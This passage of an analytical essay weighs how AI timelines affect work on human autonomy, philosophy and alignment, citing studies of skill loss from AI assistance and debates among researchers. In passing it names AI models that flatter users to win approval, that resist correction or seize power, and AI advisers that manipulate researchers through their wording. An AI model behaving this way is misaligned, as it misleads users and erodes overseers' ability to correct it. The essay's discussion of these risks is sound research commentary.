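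How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use it. Participants who had the assistant but reported never using it solved 89%, well above the control group, so the people who avoided asking for answers were probably more able or more motivated to begin with.

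The sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour and the test followed immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day. The control group had also had more practice, which could explain the whole difference in solving without any damage to anyone's reasoning. That explanation would still fit the Cosmos Institute's claim that people fail to develop abilities they don't practise.

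Other studies also link AI use to poorer skill development, with exceptions. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the cost of asking AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when the cost was lower, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. Their assisted scores also overestimated how well they would do alone, so an employer who sees only assisted work could easily miss the loss. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that the study links to AI was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of elite student contests. The likely reason is that the strongest programmers use AI to supplement their practice, while others use it to replace practice.

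AI can also extend what people are able to do. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. About 37% described work they previously couldn't do, while 45% described doing familiar work faster. These are self-reports from people at a company that sells AI tools, and people often overestimate what they have learned. Still, any assessment of AI's effects on autonomy has to include people who can now build things they couldn't before.

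In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying how people decide how to live than work on fractions and puzzles does. They used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs and for users who handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software. Some users asked for ready-made romantic messages over dozens of exchanges and apparently sent them word for word. A few people later regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted and wrote that the words weren't really theirs.

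These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 severe cases of possible belief distortion daily. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, so a company that trains its models to win approval may make the problem worse without intending to. Human raters agreed with the classifier's ratings to within one level in over 95% of cases, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because "mild" is within one level of both "none" and "moderate". Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check the conversations.

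Sharma and colleagues also point out that losing a skill doesn't necessarily make someone less autonomous. A sailor who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill, yet still controls where to go. By this standard, a lower score on fractions is not in itself a loss of autonomy. Liu and colleagues therefore have good causal evidence about skills that may matter little for autonomy, while Sharma and colleagues have evidence about autonomy but no control group. A better test would be to give randomly chosen people an assistant for a year and then measure how well they make personal decisions without it.

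Present harm is a reason to act now, with or without a forecast. But the Cosmos Institute worries most about a slow erosion of judgement, and this part of its case is strongest on long timelines. Small daily losses could add up to a large one if people use assistants like today's for twenty years. If transformative AI arrives in two years, most of that erosion will not have happened, and what people need from their own judgement may have changed completely.

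### When people who disagree about dates want the same policies

For years, many people in AI ethics who worked on present harms and many who worried about advanced AI saw each other as rivals. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate several questions on which people can differ: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are and how extreme they might be. Today's AI can have long-lasting effects. If a generation learns not to expect privacy because it uses apps that collect large amounts of data, for example, the change could last for decades even if AI never improves.

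Prunkl and Whittlestone also describe a dispute in which dates caused needless confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against this by citing a survey showing that experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was close. The real disagreement was about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

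Stix and Maas (2021) suggest in *Bridging the Gap* that people concerned with the present and people concerned with the distant future should cooperate through "incompletely theorised agreements", a term from constitutional law for agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why. Supporters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights reached this kind of agreement. In AI policy, both camps could support limits on systems that secretly shape what people see and believe. The first camp would do so because companies and governments already use such systems, and the second because a regime could one day use them to make its values permanent. Both also have reason to fight AI-made disinformation.

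This is good evidence that some work on autonomy and truth-seeking is worthwhile on every timeline, but much weaker evidence that it is the best work to do on every timeline. Suppose both camps support a law against covert manipulation by chatbots. They could still disagree about how much time and funding it deserves. A campaigner who expects transformative AI in 2028 might spend one week on the law and the rest of the year on preventing a takeover, while one who expects it in 2060 might spend ten years on the law.

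Stix and Maas acknowledge that their own proposal relies on a view of timing. They say people should set a disagreement aside only if it is hard to resolve and the practical problem is urgent, so anyone who recommends doing this for AI policy has already judged that AI policy is urgent. If it could wait, the camps might do better to settle their disagreement first, which could lead both to a different policy. Prunkl and Whittlestone likewise accept that the choice between working on current and advanced AI depends partly on how fast people expect AI to progress.

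Agreement can also be too vague to be useful. Almost everyone could sign a statement that AI should respect human autonomy, even people who would never agree on whether an assistant should refuse to write a user's love letters. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements to name specific policies.

### Four questions to ask of a project

A planner who accepts that autonomy matters still has to decide what to do about it. Four questions help to show how far a particular project depends on the date:

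- Does the work pay off before transformative AI arrives?
- Does the good survive the transition?
- Could later AI supply it more cheaply?
- What else could the same people do?

Three projects that the Cosmos Institute's supporters might favour get quite different answers.

### A reasoning tool that is ready within a year

The Cosmos Institute has funded Priori, a tool that exposes hidden assumptions in conversations with AI. A team that started on a similar tool now could have users by late 2027, so the tool would fail only on the shortest timelines.

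Some of the benefits would last. A sensible decision made in 2027 doesn't become a bad one because AI has since improved, and a habit of looking for assumptions is useful for as long as people still make decisions. But the tool may not create the habit. A program that lists assumptions does part of its users' thinking, and they may be no better at finding assumptions without it. Two people with Cosmos grants are studying how tools like Priori work in practice.

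Later AI could almost certainly build a better tool for less money. But someone has to want to provide it, and Sharma and colleagues' finding about approval ratings suggests that companies might do better by flattering their users. People with poor judgement would also struggle to tell whether a new AI adviser deserved their trust. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that aligned superintelligence could solve some, but not all, of the problems of a rapid transition, and that some of these problems will arrive before it does. A tool that helps people before then is useful even if a better one soon replaces it.

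The last question is harder for the team to answer. Liu and colleagues regard measures aimed at users as "band-aids" and want developers to change how the assistants behave. If the team could persuade one large AI company to have its assistant offer students a hint before an answer, it might reach millions of people who would never install a separate tool.

### A school reform that takes fifteen years

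Suppose a reformer wants schools to teach children to reason for themselves, and expects the full effect in 2041. Interpolating between Scott Alexander's published probabilities gives about a 66% chance that AGI will have arrived by then. By the formula for slow projects, the reform would have to be about three times as valuable as a quick alternative to be the better choice, or a little more than twice as valuable on Toby Ord's forecast.

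That calculation is too harsh if schools still matter after AGI arrives. Alexander thinks offices may well be slow to adopt AGI. If they are, pupils who finish school in 2041 might enter a fairly familiar world, even if AGI arrived in 2035.

Whether a school reform keeps its value depends on what the schools teach. McCord believes that children who have practised working out what they believe, and when to defer to an authority, are better prepared than children who have learned to code. His own children have weekly sessions on questions such as who is right when their father and an AI disagree. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen, a founding fellow of Cosmos, expects knowledge to earn people less. He guesses that two-thirds of those who now do very well by going to good schools and following the rules could lose their position within 20 to 25 years. If he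 is right, a reform that raises exam results would lose much of its value, while practice in judgement might become more valuable.

An AI tutor might soon lead such discussions well and at almost no cost, so a reformer who plans to spend fifteen years training teachers to lead them could find after five that AI does it better. But a tutor can't do the practice for pupils, who have to do their own thinking just as they have to do their own exercise. Children also can't wait for cheaper tutoring, since someone who is eight in 2027 will be an adult by 2037. These are good reasons to help children now with existing methods, but much weaker reasons to begin a reform that helps nobody until 2041.

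The alternatives to teaching reasoning depend on who is deciding. Most teachers could not switch to securing AI models, so their alternative is usually to teach something else. A foundation can spend the same money on almost anything, so it has to compare funding this teaching with everything from malaria nets to alignment research.

### Local institutions of self-government

A residents' association can repair a playground within months, but the civic habits that impressed Tocqueville take much longer to form. An organiser who starts with small projects can therefore achieve something on nearly every timeline, although building those habits requires a long one.

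McCord gives two reasons to value such institutions, and only the first could weaken as AI improves. That reason, which he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that no central planner can gather all the knowledge scattered among the people of a society. The Cosmos Institute's *Content Highlights* lists an essay that extends this point to AI, with the subtitle "Why even superintelligence needs a price". But AI that could observe far more of an economy than any official might weaken the argument, because it rests on limits to what planners can know. The second reason is that people learn to govern themselves by doing it, in townships, juries and churches, which remains true however capable a planner becomes.

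Local institutions might survive but lose their power. A town council could keep meeting after a few companies or a national government had taken control of the AI systems that run the town's economy. Whether self-government survives therefore depends partly on events that local organisers cannot influence.

Later AI could draft a town's by-laws, translate its meetings and summarise residents' objections, which would make organising easier. But it could not provide self-government, because a town that lets an AI system make its decisions is no longer governing itself. Another reason not to wait is that Cowen expects that people will have to rebuild nearly all their institutions as AI spreads, and neighbours who already trust one another and have run something together would probably do this better than strangers.

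The date matters most for the alternatives to this work. A talented organiser might do more by joining a campaign for state legislation on AI companies if transformative AI is a year away, but by building local groups that later campaigns could draw on if it is twenty years away.

### "The future will be weirder than that"

All three projects assume that people will keep making decisions in a world they would recognise. Some critics think transformative AI would make such plans obsolete. They object to plans in which AI changes one thing and leaves the rest of society unchanged. Some animal advocates, for example, expect AGI to make cultivated meat cheap but also expect farming lobbies to keep it off the market, as they try to do today. But an AI that can do everything people can do, only faster, would also replace the lobbyists, the campaigners and perhaps the legislators. Training charity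 workers to use AI has a similar problem, because the systems keep getting easier to use and may eventually replace the workers.

If AI systems did research a hundred times faster than people, they would make five centuries of progress in five years, and nobody in 1526 could have written a useful plan for the schools of 2026.

The objection is strong against the school reform and against any hope that a town council will matter in the same way in 2050. It does not apply to benefits that people enjoy before transformative AI arrives. It also does not refute McCord's claim about purpose, since people might still love their children and deliberate about the good in an unrecognisable world. But if all the means to those ends have changed, the claim is very little help in deciding which institutions to build now.

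Cowen disagrees with the critics about speed. He accepts that AI will be very powerful, but thinks it will take much longer than a year or two to rebuild the world around it, because people are slow to change. He notes that the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well, although he doesn't expect AI to take that long. If he is right, human judgement will still matter a great deal for a long and demanding period after very capable AI exists, and work on judgement would be worth more then than it is now. But this defence relies on a forecast of how fast society changes once the technology exists.

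If nobody can foresee what the world will need after transformative AI, every project aimed at that period becomes harder to justify, and good that people can do now looks better by comparison. This strengthens the case for the reasoning tool over the school reform. It does much less to favor the tool over work to prevent an AI takeover, because that work is aimed at the transition itself and doesn't require predicting life in 2050.

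### Preparing despite uncertainty

Another reply is that many of the same pressures exist even without AGI. Governments already use AI to watch their critics, a few companies control the leading models and much of the computing power, and competition rewards whoever deploys a system first. If AGI takes thirty years, narrower systems will still change work, schools and politics in stages. A society that handles those changes badly could reach AGI divided, distrustful and used to following automated advice, and would then be more likely to handle AGI badly too.

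This is a good argument against doing nothing until the forecasts become clearer. It gives people who expect AGI in three years and people who expect it in thirty many tasks in common. But sharing tasks does little to settle how urgent each one is or how much money it should get, and people who make this argument can accept that timelines should influence both.

The critics are describing life after transformative AI, while the case for preparing anyway rests mostly on the years before it, so both can be right. If transformative AI is thirty years away, most of the people an autonomy project could help will live through a long period of gradual change, and the project can do a great deal of good. If it is two years away, most of the project's potential value would come after a change that nobody understands. A planner therefore needs some idea of how far away transformative AI is to weigh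 these arguments.

It is also uncertain how much the later danger would fall if people were better prepared. Citizens who reason well may choose better leaders and resist manipulation, but nobody has measured how much this would lower the chance of a catastrophe. Two years of slightly better public debate might not lower it much.

### Duty, vocation and the next grant

People can have good reasons for this work that don't depend on a forecast. A teacher has a duty to the pupils in the classroom today. A philosopher may have a vocation for helping people reason, and would perhaps be miserable and ineffective as a lobbyist. A tool that helps someone avoid a bad decision next week does some good whatever happens in 2030. Each of these reasons can make the work permissible and good. A strict utilitarian would object that people must always do whatever does the most good, so even the teacher needs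 a forecast. Most other moral views leave people more freedom to choose among worthwhile lives.

Respect for autonomy can also limit what people may do. The Cosmos Institute takes from Mill the view that a gain in welfare cannot simply outweigh a loss of autonomy. Someone who accepts this has a reason not to deceive the public about AI, even in a good cause and even if transformative AI is a year away. Such a rule is nearly timeline-agnostic, because people can usually follow it without taking money or staff from anything else, though some would break it to prevent a large enough catastrophe. But the rule only forbids certain acts, so a foundation cannot use it to decide how much to spend on promoting autonomy.

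Even if a project's value doesn't depend on when transformative AI arrives, a funder needs a forecast to compare it with a project whose value does. Suppose a foundation can fund either a reasoning tool or a team that tests AI models for deception. The tool is worth 4 units whenever transformative AI arrives. The testing is worth 10 if transformative AI arrives in two years and 2 if it arrives in twenty, and the foundation considers only those two dates. It should fund the tool if it puts the chance of early arrival below 25%, and the testing if it puts the chance above that.

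The Cosmos Institute makes grants, so it faces this choice itself. McCord says the danger he worries about most is that AI will erode people's capacity for inquiry, judgement and self-government. He does not need a forecast to justify devoting his own life to that problem. But to advise a donor who could otherwise pay for work against an AI takeover, he would need to estimate how likely a takeover is, how soon it might come and how much the donor's money could do to prevent it.

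## Do short timelines make philosophical questions more urgent?

In the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote of "philosophy with a deadline" and considered when philosophical questions can wait. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading guide to the chapter, he treats a discovery as a way of getting knowledge earlier than the world would otherwise have had it. An earlier answer makes a lot of difference for questions about AI safety, but little for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, which later people or machines will probably be better at answering. Bostrom therefore advised people to work on time-sensitive problems and leave the timeless ones.

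The advice to wait also depends on a forecast. If machines that are excellent at philosophy arrive in 2028, someone who solves a timeless puzzle in 2027 gives the world the answer one year early, compared with 73 years early if the machines arrive in 2100. Short timelines therefore make most philosophy less worth doing now. They can make a question more urgent only if people need the answer before those machines can supply it.

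### An argument in three premises

The case for working on a philosophical question before transformative AI arrives needs three premises:

1. Before or during the transition to transformative AI, people will make a decision that depends on the question and is hard to reverse.
2. AI systems will not have answered the question reliably by then.
3. Human work now can improve the decision.

If no such decision depends on the question, it can wait. If AI will answer it in time, people can leave it to AI. If human work can't help, the question may be a poor use of philosophers' time even if it matters enormously, and it would be better to postpone the decision.

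None of the premises includes a date, but timing affects whether human work can help, because an earlier decision leaves less time for that work. Whether AI will have the answer in time depends more on whether it becomes good at philosophy before people have to decide. Either order is possible, whether the decision comes in 2028 or 2050.

### What people can leave to superintelligence

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought examine which problems can wait in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue against the view that only alignment needs work now. On that view, a misaligned superintelligence will take over and make every other problem irrelevant, while an aligned one will solve the rest for us.

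Their reply starts with how much AI could speed up research. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that AI research effort would be growing at least 25-fold a year when it matched the human total. They think this would probably produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. People and institutions would not speed up nearly as much. If the events of the century from 1925 had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that a decision made in 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. At the same pace, diplomats who spent five years negotiating a treaty would have started with the technology of 1925 and finished with that of 1975.

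MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some work can wait. There is little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better, and they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology. But other problems arrive before superintelligence can help. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the superintelligence that could have undone the coup.

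Some opportunities also close early. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and the last major international agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years with little change. Politicians and chief executives usually hold office for years, so people who want to influence who is in charge during an intelligence explosion have to act well before it begins. People can also influence what help they get from AI. For example, governments could change the rules that stop officials from using the best models, and researchers could prepare data and well-posed questions so that AI can help a few months sooner.

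This is a good reply to the view that only alignment matters. But most of the examples call for lawyers, diplomats and engineers more than for philosophers. The argument also depends at least as much on how fast the change happens as on when it happens. If an intelligence explosion began in 2045, the same opportunities would close, but people would have had almost two decades to use them. If progress never accelerated, institutions could correct many of their mistakes by trial and error, as they usually do.

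### The moral status of AI systems

Companies don't know whether any of the AI systems they build can suffer, and they may soon build enormous numbers of them. Bostrom, who wrote a paper on digital minds with the researcher Carl Shulman, says it is "becoming urgent" to work out how people could live alongside AIs that have moral status and political rights.

At least some of the decisions would be hard to reverse. If every copy of an AI system had a vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest would win elections, and they would be unlikely to vote away their own rights. A decision to give AI systems no protection might also last, because industries would come to depend on it.

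AI may not be much help with these questions in time, because companies have reasons to influence what it tells people about itself. Forethought expects customers to want companions that act as if they have feelings, and developers to benefit from systems that deny being sentient or claim to enjoy serving people. Training a system to behave in any of these ways would make what it says poor evidence about whether it can suffer.

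Philosophers are unlikely to explain consciousness by 2028, but they have a better chance of working out how to act without an explanation. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that any sentient digital mind should at least be able to express its interests accurately, refuse a task for good reasons, and indicate that it wants to leave its situation. They think regulation should not depend on agreement about which systems are conscious. They also warn that more freedom could help AI systems gain power gradually, although it might give them less reason to seize it by force.

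So on short timelines, the theory of consciousness probably does not meet the third premise, while the question of how to act under uncertainty meets all three. Some precautions are also cheap. For example, a company that stores a retired model can revive it later if people conclude that they owed it something, which makes retirement easier to reverse.

### The values that companies train into models

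Developers also have to decide how their models should behave, and many write this down in a *model specification*. Forethought gives the example of an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president. If the president orders something that might be unconstitutional, how confident must the AI be that it is unconstitutional before refusing?

Nobody can leave this decision entirely to a wiser AI, because a model needs some values before it can advise anyone, and those values will partly shape its advice. For example, a flattering model may not give a developer a useful answer about whether flattery is bad.

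The decision is fairly easy to reverse, because a company can rewrite its specification for the next model. But a mistake that was easy to fix at first could become permanent if early choices set the standard for later systems, or if a model becomes able to resist correction.

Philosophers can do useful work even if transformative AI is only a year or two away. In a few months, a philosopher could write a set of difficult cases about conflicting orders, which a company could use in its next round of training. This work is useful only if the company can make a model follow a specification, so it cannot replace technical alignment research.

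### Agreements to share power

The United States and China might both be better off agreeing now that whichever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits. Suppose each has a 50% chance of winning, and the value of a share of the world's resources is the square root of that share, because the first tenth matters much more than the last. Without a deal, the winner takes everything and each country's expected value is 0.5. If the winner keeps 80% and the loser gets 20%, each country's expected value rises to 0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2, or about 0.67, so both should sign.

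Once the United States has won, the deal would reduce the value it gets from 1 to about 0.89, so it would no longer want to sign. In this example, either country stops wanting the deal once it thinks its chance of winning exceeds about 81%. An aligned superintelligence might design a much better treaty, but the country that controlled it would have no selfish reason to accept one. The deadline for a deal is therefore when a likely winner emerges, which could be years before transformative AI arrives.

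This is a strong case for acting early, but only a small part of the work is philosophical. Philosophers can help define a fair share. Diplomats have to persuade each government to sign, and engineers have to find ways to check that it complies, which MacAskill and Moorhouse regard as very hard. A treaty could easily take longer than a two-year timeline allows.

### Infinite ethics

*Infinite ethics* is about how to compare actions if the universe contains infinitely many people. If there are already infinitely many happy lives, saving one more person leaves total happiness infinite, so the goal of maximising it gives no reason to save anyone. Philosophers have proposed several fixes, all controversial.

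Few, if any, decisions in the next few years seem to depend on which repair is right. Doctors will go on saving patients, and AI companies will not change their specifications because someone has found a better way to rank infinite worlds. Infinite ethics therefore does not satisfy the first premise and fits Bostrom's description of a question to leave for later.

The exception would be a decision that permanently committed civilisation to one moral theory, such as building an AI to maximise total happiness across the universe, or settling other galaxies according to a fixed plan. Even then, postponing the decision would be easier than resolving infinite ethics in time. Forethought suggests a temporary international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, so that people could think about the question with the help of superintelligence.

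### Wei Dai's case for more time

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, thinks that many of these questions lead back to *metaphilosophy*, the study of how philosophical questions get answered and what makes an answer correct. Philosophers have no agreed way to tell when they have made progress, whereas physicists can test their theories by experiment. MacAskill hopes that society can reach a "viatopia", a state from which a very good future is likely. Dai replies that this seems to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy convincing enough for everyone to accept.

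Dai thinks the breakthrough could take at least several decades, judging by similar fields such as the philosophy of mathematics. Derek Parfit's work gives this estimate some support. He spent decades on *On What Matters*, trying to settle central questions of ethics, and convinced few other philosophers. If Dai is right and transformative AI is two years away, hiring more philosophers will not solve the problem. In that case, short timelines are a stronger reason to delay AI, perhaps for decades, than to hurry philosophy.

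Dai also fears that premature work could do harm. People who build careers on a supposed solution will want to believe that it works, and may then resist a pause. He would rather have philosophers start by explaining the problems to AI researchers and decision-makers, because the problems are so hard to solve directly. Explaining them could take months instead of decades, so it suits a short timeline.

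*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, an essay on the problems that would remain if AI were aligned, makes a similar case for anyone who expects transformative AI within ten years. A mistake about any one of several problems could be catastrophic, and most research addresses only one of them. The essay favours a pause, with doubts about whether governments would agree to one and whether it would help. Even knowing the right answer may not be enough. According to the essay, nearly all moral philosophers agree that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues.

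One objection to Dai is that a complete solution isn't necessary, because people can reduce the chance of a bad decision without one. A short delay might provide much of the benefit. If each doubling of the available time adds the same value, going from six months to a year is worth as much as going from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve.

Dai thinks longer delays could be worth much more than that, because society may have to solve several problems together. Suppose society has a 50% chance of solving each problem with no delay, and each decade of delay halves the chance of failure. The table shows the results for four independent problems of this kind.

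| Length of delay | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

With one problem, the second decade adds half as much as the first, and with four, it adds slightly more. Going from six months to a year adds only about one percentage point. But the example assumes that people work at their usual pace and that only complete success counts. Six months could be very valuable if AI could do years of philosophy in a month, or if solving three of the four problems were nearly as good as solving all of them.

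### Could AI do the philosophy?

Many people expect AI to work at that pace. If a system were as good as the best human philosophers, a company could run thousands of copies day and night, and their work would not require laboratories or clinical trials. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives perhaps 60% odds that AI could in principle find the right answers to important moral questions. The blogger rates current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates.

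One of its arguments compares AI development with evolution. Evolution didn't select people for getting philosophy right, but they gained some philosophical knowledge because it made them generally intelligent. Developers could aim for philosophical ability directly, so they might do better. This argument assumes that people have a good deal of philosophical knowledge, which is one of the things Dai doubts.

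Bentham's Bulldog also describes two ways to train such systems. In one, the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and the best systems then grade the next generation. This relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. But a brilliant Kantian and a brilliant utilitarian might both get top marks and still disagree about what to do. In a Forethought podcast, Moorhouse doubts that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

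The other method, from Carl Shulman, is to train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. Developers would see which system did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, and then ask it about ethics. This at least starts with a real test, but it could fail if good reasoning about physics differs from good reasoning about morality, or if getting morality right depends on starting with the right intuitions.

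Even if both methods eventually work, AI could become good at philosophy too late, because developers can more easily train it on code and mathematics, where they can check the answers. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* expects AI to become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, so an intelligence explosion would come first. A reader objected that a superintelligence would almost by definition be better at philosophy than people. Both can be right, because a system that could advise people wisely in 2030 wouldn't help with a constitution for AI that they adopted in 2029. The 60% estimate doesn't settle the timing, because Bentham's Bulldog gives no date for it.

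A more modest proposal is to use AI as an assistant. It could list every serious view on a question, the objections to each and the replies, and leave the conclusion to people. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros, who expect a great deal from such tools, argue in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* that AI could change philosophy as much as writing did.

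Dai answers that the map would soon become too big to read. If every claim has three replies, there are 59,049 replies at the tenth step alone. People would then have to trust the AI to choose which ones matter, and that choice requires philosophical judgement. Philosophers who have read the same literature already reach different conclusions.

### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), is more optimistic than Dai about how much philosophy has to come first. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but is giving his own views. He sees philosophy partly as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, people know what honesty means between friends, but they have little practice applying that concept to a machine that can predict how a listener will react to every sentence.

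He wants AI to extend such concepts in ways that people would endorse after reflection, which he calls *human-like philosophy*. The word "human-like" matters because there may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts, particularly in ethics. This is a problem for Bostrom's advice to leave questions to cleverer minds, because a superintelligence might be much better than people at physics and still extend "fairness" in a way that no human would accept, without making a mistake by its own standards.

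Carlsmith separates the ability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to have the ability by default, because a superintelligence could work out how people would reflect. Getting it to reason that way when making its own decisions is harder. Developers can check old forecasts against what happened but have no comparable test for a moral conclusion.

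Most philosophical mistakes don't ruin the future. People already live with disagreements about questions as trivial as whether a hot dog is a sandwich and as serious as abortion. Carlsmith therefore rejects the idea that humanity must solve ethics, or even know what procedure would solve it, before building advanced AI. He thinks humanity needs to take the next few steps well. He would first build AI systems that don't try to seize power and that help with less delicate research, then use them to work out how to train AI for the more delicate questions.

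Manipulation is the main problem he thinks may not be able to wait, because the AI systems that help with the research will already be talking to the researchers. Suppose one of them asks whether some way of presenting evidence would be manipulative. It may predict that one wording will get a "yes" and another a "no", so it can't ask neutrally and has to use its own idea of manipulation to choose the wording. If that idea is slightly wrong, people could approve a long series of bad decisions without noticing.

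This example meets all three premises. The danger begins before superintelligence, the AI systems that might answer the question are the ones people need to check, and Carlsmith proposes work that can begin now. Developers could collect excellent examples of people reasoning through real dilemmas about manipulation, train models on them, and test how the models handle new cases. They could also use tools that partly show how a model reached its answer.

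Few people seem to be doing this. A commenter on Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* agreed that the area deserved more work but could not imagine many people moving into it, because it had no research agenda broken into manageable problems and training programmes for new researchers did not include it. Carlsmith has since supplied part of an agenda. How well it works is unknown, but with so few people in the area, a capable newcomer might add a lot.

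Dai and Carlsmith disagree most about whether people will be able to notice and correct early mistakes. If people can, it makes sense to start with imperfect AI advisers and improve them. But a delay looks much better if the advisers' mistakes also damage people's ability to notice mistakes. Manipulation is worrying on either view because it could cause that damage.

### Urgency and priority

A nearer deadline makes it more harmful to put off a piece of work, but it also means we are less likely to finish it in time. Which effect is larger depends on how long the work takes.

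Suppose philosophers trying to write good rules for conflicting orders have a 50% chance of finishing in each year they work on it. Suppose also that metaphilosophy is equally likely to take any length of time between 10 and 40 years. The table gives the chance of finishing each project before the decision.

| Years until the decision | Rules, starting now | Rules, starting in a year | Metaphilosophy, starting now | Metaphilosophy, starting in a year |
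|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 33% | 30% |
| 30 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 67% | 63% |

A nearer deadline makes work more urgent only while the work still has a reasonable chance of finishing. If the decision moves from ten years away to two, work on the rules becomes much more urgent, because a year's delay lowers the chance of finishing by 25 percentage points instead of a tenth of a point. If the decision moves from twenty years away to ten, starting soon on metaphilosophy no longer matters, because the chance of finishing falls from 33% to zero.

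Urgent work may still not be the best work to do. Suppose the rules are worth 100 if they are ready in time, and the same team could instead spend the next two years on a security project worth 80. With ten years left, the team should do the security project first, because it would still have eight years for the rules and would almost certainly finish both. With two years left, the team can only do one, and the rules have an expected value of only 75. It should therefore choose the security project, even though the shorter timeline has made the rules more urgent. If the security project were worth 60, the team should work on the rules instead.

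The same numbers help to explain the dispute over metaphilosophy. With two years left, doubling the speed of research would still give no chance of finishing, while making it ten times faster would give the same 33% chance as delaying the decision by 18 years. People who think AI can speed up philosophy that much without lowering its quality have a reason to invest in AI philosophers, while those who don't have a reason to seek a delay. Research with no chance of being finished could still have some value, for example if it teaches later AI systems which arguments people have already rejected.

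The deadline for answering a philosophical question can differ from the date when transformative AI arrives. A company may choose the values for its next model within months, so a philosopher who expects transformative AI in 2045 could still have good reason to work on model specifications this year. A philosopher who expects it in 2028 could also have good reason to leave the theory of consciousness alone.

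## Which alignment research loses value as timelines shorten?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and some of their work can improve the models that companies are building now. For example, a better method for monitoring an AI agent's actions could be in use within months. Researchers in *agent foundations* study what an agent is, how an ideal agent would make decisions, and what it would take for a very capable agent to accept correction. Their work may take decades to change how anyone builds AI.

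Under the formula for slow projects, a theory that takes twenty years to develop has almost no value to someone confident that AGI will arrive in 2028. Several alignment researchers reject that conclusion, for different reasons.

### The 2022 argument that dates rarely matter

*AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2022) argues that timelines hardly affect what alignment researchers should work on. Wentworth estimates that implementing, testing and deploying the best available alignment idea would take at most about 18 months. If AGI is further off than that, he thinks researchers should look for better ideas and a deeper understanding, whether they have three years or thirty. For recruitment, the cut-off is about five years, below which it may be better to hire an experienced person who can contribute now than a brilliant student who needs years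 of training.

Wentworth wrote that dates start to matter once there is a nontrivial chance of AGI arriving within the 18-month cut-off. In 2022 this was close to saying that timelines don't matter at all, because most forecasters were very confident that AGI would not arrive that soon. That is no longer true. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and even Toby Ord's broad forecast gave transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within five years. By Wentworth's rule, anyone who accepts these forecasts should let them influence both research and hiring.

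Some readers doubted the argument even for longer timelines. Daniel Paleka pointed out that if AGI arrives within ten years, the first dangerous models will probably resemble today's, but after ten to thirty years they may not. Methods for reading the internal workings of today's models might fail completely on a different design. Wentworth replied that researchers should then ask directly which design will come first, since the design affects the date and not the other way round. But the date can also affect the design. Another reader, Adam Jermyn, imagined humanity losing the ability to make computer chips, which would delay AGI by a long time and let people invent quite different kinds of AI. So a researcher who can't tell which design will come first can still learn something from a timeline forecast.

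Jacob Cannell's objection was about careers. He thinks scientists make the early, abstract contributions to a technology and engineers make the last ones, so a theorist's chance to influence it ends long before anyone builds it. Others had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers began experimenting with aircraft. Cannell thinks that if AGI is less than ten years away, most of the important early theory already exists, and nobody should begin a research career that will produce nothing for five years. If it is less than five years away, he thinks a researcher should perhaps retrain as an engineer or get to know the people who will build it.

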